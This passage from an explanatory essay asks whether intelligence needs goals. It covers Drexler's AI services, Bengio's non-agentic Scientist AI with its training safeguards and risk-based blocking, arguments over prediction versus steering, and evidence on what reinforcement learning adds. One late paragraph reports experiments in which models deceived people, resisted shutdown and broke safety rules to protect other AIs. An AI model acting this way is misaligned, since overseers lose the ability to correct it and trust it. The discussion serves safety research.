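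Ngo also expected that, if several kinds of training could produce AGI, economic pressure would favour the kinds that produce agents. The broader the job, the more it helps if an AI can find its own ways of doing it.

These arguments are compatible, because the example of the visual system concerns what is possible and the argument about money concerns what companies are likely to build. Training an agent doesn't settle how ambitious its goals will be. In discussing whether an AI told to solve a mathematical problem would turn the solar system into computers, Ngo noted that someone who wants a coffee doesn't usually order ten in case nine fail to arrive. If training rewarded the AI only for solving problems by thinking, it might acquire the goal of solving them that way and never consider seizing more hardware.

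### Services in place of agents

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a way to get superintelligent abilities without a superintelligent agent. AI systems would provide services, such as translating documents or designing machines, and one of these services would be developing new ones. People could still build agents, but these would be one product among many. Designing a bridge, for example, involves proposing shapes, simulating loads and estimating costs. Separate programs could do all of this without any of them having the goal of getting the bridge built.

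Drexler uses the orthogonality thesis to answer a common argument for AI risk. Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek survival and resources, because these help achieve almost any goal. Drexler replies that some goals don't lead to this behavior. If any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, then a very high level can be combined with a limited one, such as translating a particular page with the computer provided.

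In a shorter essay, *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, Drexler separates learning from doing. People call children intelligent because of what they can learn, and adults because of what they can do. An expert who could no longer form new memories would still be highly skilled. In people, learning and acting always go together, but AI developers usually train and test a system before deploying it. Drexler concludes that intelligence is a resource for solving problems that people can apply to any number of tasks without creating a being with aims.

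Drexler accepts that powerful agents are possible, but thinks they would add surprisingly little value. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), however, describes the leading AI companies as focusing on agents that can plan and act across almost all human tasks. In 2018, the *AGI Safety Literature Review* had reported the concern that people may not be able to resist turning a safe tool into an agent, because an AI can help them more when they hand over more tasks to it.

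The companies' choice is evidence about demand, but it doesn't show that Drexler's services wouldn't work. The review raises the more awkward possibility that a group of tools could behave like an agent even if none of them is one. Suppose one program writes sales pitches, another sends them to customers, and a third keeps whichever pitches bring in the most money. None of the programs plans to increase revenue, but together they pursue it quite effectively.

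### How Scientist AI would work

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, wants to build a system that understands the world without wanting to change it. In a 2025 paper, he and his colleagues call this system Scientist AI. They say a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and ways of affecting the world, which they call affordances. Someone with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but can hardly affect anything. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would affect the world only by reporting probabilities.

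The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and gives more weight to those that fit the data well and are simple. As in Legg and Hutter's formula, the weight for simplicity falls exponentially with the length of the description. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\,P(y \mid x, T)$$

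Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is a possible answer, $D$ is the data and $T$ is a theory. Suppose two theories of how a drug works have equal weight. The first implies a 20% chance that a given dose will damage the liver, and the second implies no chance. Scientist AI should answer 10%. Because both theories fit the data equally well, an ordinary neural network might settle on the second theory and answer zero.

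Each question has only one correct probability, given the data and the initial weights, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effects. Real training only approximates this, so Bengio and colleagues had to consider whether goals could arise from the errors.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this with what they call consequence-invariant training, which must never reward a predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. Suppose a system predicts a run on a bank, and the prediction frightens customers into withdrawing their money. The prediction comes true, and a poorly designed training process would reward the system for it. Over time, such training could favour systems that make their own predictions come true. Under the 2026 design, developers could record the bank run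 as data for a later system, but it couldn't affect the training of the system that predicted it.

The design also separates facts from what people say. If someone writes online that a vaccine is dangerous, the data records that this person wrote it. The system has to estimate separately whether the vaccine is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues hope that the system will learn to explain people's lies and ambitions without imitating them.

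Any agency would come from ordinary code around the predictor, and people can inspect that code. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The predictor would estimate how likely the patch was to cause harm, and the code would block it if the risk was too high.

The 2026 paper also proves a bound on the chance of getting a dangerous predictor by accident:

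$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, when possible predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most by which training could multiply that share. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

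It is hard to show that both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues reason that a complicated plot would require many false reassurances that fit together, which is unlikely to happen by chance. They add that training wouldn't favor such a pattern if it never rewards consequences. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't measure either number. The paper also lacks a finished method for labelling the data, and it doesn't cover misuse or the safety of agents that people build around the predictor. Scientist AI shows how someone might separate competence from goals, but not yet that the result would be as capable as an agent.

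The 2025 paper describes how to turn Scientist AI into an agent. A user asks it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, takes that action, reports the result and asks again. The user supplies the goal, and the predictor's knowledge is the same as it was before it was used this way. If Scientist AI worked, this would be an unusually clear case of adding motivation to existing competence.

### Whether finding things out requires steering

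Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that anyone could build a superintelligence that only predicts. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they divide intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering towards particular outcomes. Two excellent predictors with the same information will make similar predictions because there is only one reality to predict, whereas excellent generals on opposite sides of a war will steer towards opposite results.

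Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Bostrom that skill doesn't determine goals, but they argue that very good prediction requires steering. A physicist may need an experiment to find out which theory is correct. If the magnets prove too weak halfway through building the apparatus, the physicist has to notice and get stronger ones. Even thinking involves deciding which ideas to pursue and in what order. This argument goes further than Legg and Hutter's objection to the "insightful spectator", because it implies that someone who only watches won't be very good at prediction.

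Bengio and colleagues partly answered this question in 2025, when they proposed using probabilities to design experiments. Suppose two equally likely theories both predict that a metal will expand when heated, but only one predicts that it will become magnetic when cooled. Cooling the metal would show which theory is right and provide one bit of information, while heating it would provide none. A program could work this out from the predictions alone, without preferring either theory.

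The program would still be steering towards information. The 2026 design also includes a component that learns to suggest useful intermediate ideas, such as the outline of a proof, so it too has to choose what to think about. Yudkowsky and Soares seem right that nobody can do research without some steering. A system needs motivation in the broad sense of something that leads it to apply its competence to one question before another.

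A highly intelligent AI doesn't necessarily need far-reaching goals. Choosing between two outlines of a proof affects only the next calculation. But an AI that ran a laboratory for ten years would need long-term plans about the outside world, because it would have to get money, equipment and staff. Scientists could make those decisions themselves and use the AI to rank experiments. This might be slower, in which case the economic pressure that Ngo described would favour handing the laboratory over to the AI.

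### Intelligence as the ability to survive

A biological view ties intelligence even more closely to goals. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, defines intelligence as the ability to survive. Living things depend on their surroundings, so what happens there matters to them. Nothing matters to a machine without this dependence, and Bruiger attributes its apparent intelligence to the people who made it or use it. To have intelligence of its own, an AI would have to maintain itself for its own sake. It would then have its own goals, which might conflict with its programmers'.

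Bruiger is right that we got our idea of intelligence from living things, but a concept can apply beyond the cases it came from. People got the idea of flight from birds, and engineers built aircraft that don't flap their wings. Bruiger replies that aircraft still serve a creature's wish to get from one place to another. But that wish belongs to the passengers, and the aircraft doesn't need to have it in order to fly.

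It is also hard to give the makers all the credit when a machine does what they can't. OpenAI's researchers didn't know the answers to the open problems in mathematics before the company's models solved them. Another drawback of Bruiger's definition is that it counts every living species as intelligent simply because it has survived. That may be useful for some purposes, but it does little to distinguish a physicist's abilities from a bacterium's.

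### What the second stage of training adds

The leading language models provide some evidence about whether competence needs goals. They first learn to predict text, and are then trained with reinforcement learning. Pachocki and Kaplan disagreed about whether this second stage mainly brings out skill the model already has or adds new skill. If it mainly brings out existing skill, prediction can produce competence before anyone adds goals, but if it mainly adds skill, learning to pursue goals is part of how these models become intelligent.

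Researchers often study the question by giving a model $k$ attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt is right. They call the result pass@$k$. A model with a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt will usually fail on its first try, but it has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts.

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning do better than the base models they started from when given only a few attempts, but that the base models often catch up when given many. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a small example. A model with 1.5 billion parameters got 29 school maths problems wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the original model solved all 29. Its average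 success rate on a single attempt was 23.5%, so these solutions weren't very rare.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) skipped the second stage altogether. It used a better method of drawing answers from a base model, and the results in maths, coding and science were about as good as those from reinforcement learning, with only one answer per problem. This is hard to explain unless the base model already had most of the relevant skill.

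Many attempts can also make a model look more able than it is. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guesser is almost certain to be right at least once in 64 tries. *Primitives and Paths* therefore warns against treating these rates as a perfect measure of what a base model can do.

There is also evidence that reinforcement learning produces new skills. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that it improves simple skills until a model can combine them into solutions it didn't produce before. For example, a model that got each step of a ten-step problem right half the time would solve the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. If practice raised its success on each step to 95%, it would solve the problem about 60% of the time.

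The disagreement probably comes partly from testing different problems. In a controlled study, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning enabled models to solve new problems, even when the comparison allowed 128 attempts, but only if the first stage of training had not covered the task heavily and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, takes a similar view and adds that reinforcement learning can't make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer, because there is nothing to reward.

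Longer training may matter too. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, accuracy had apparently stopped improving, but another 2,000 training steps raised it from 30% to 40.8% by the more lenient of two scoring methods. The researchers conclude that short training mostly brings out existing ability, while sustained training can add some real reasoning. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes RL's contribution in its subtitle as "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make". It notes that base models can already check their work and backtrack.

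On familiar kinds of problem, then, the second stage mostly makes a model use its competence reliably, which is motivation in the broad sense. It also adds competence on less familiar problems. Neither result shows that a model has acquired goals of its own, because a model that answers more maths questions correctly may still do nothing until someone asks it a question.

Other evidence suggests that current models sometimes pursue aims nobody gave them. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues cites experiments in which models deceived people or resisted being shut down before they had finished a task. It suggests that models may pick up human drives when they learn to imitate human writing, and that training on people's ratings makes the problem worse. *AI Safety* mentions models that broke safety rules to protect other AIs. Protecting them didn't seem to help with anything a user wanted,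 so imitation is a plausible explanation.

If that is right, the first stage isn't as free of goals as it looks. A model that has learned how a frightened person would behave can act that way when somebody connects it to tools. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that a model trained only to predict text isn't goal-directed, but that the right prompt and surrounding code could make it act as if it were. The model may therefore learn many possible motives as part of its knowledge of people, and later training may make some of them much more stable. Measuring how goal-directed the same model is before and after the second stage would test this more directly than counting correct answers.

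### Why some safety researchers keep Legg and Hutter's definition

Someone worried about losing control of AI has to consider the whole system that people switch on, including whatever makes it act. Legg and Hutter's definition is appealing for this reason. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review*, it measures what matters for control.

Suppose a company has a predictor that only answers questions. The company then connects it to email and a bank account, and adds a program that repeatedly asks it how to increase profits and carries out the answers. By Ngo's definition, the predictor is as intelligent as before. Legg and Hutter's definition applies to the new agent as a whole, which can achieve far more than the predictor alone. Regulators deciding what to allow would want to know about that increase.

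The review combines the definition with the orthogonality thesis and warns that good goals won't appear automatically as an AI gets smarter. Measuring how well an agent achieves any given goal is useful here because it indicates how much harm a bad goal could do. But the measure could also make the unconnected predictor look safe, even if connecting it took only a few lines of code.
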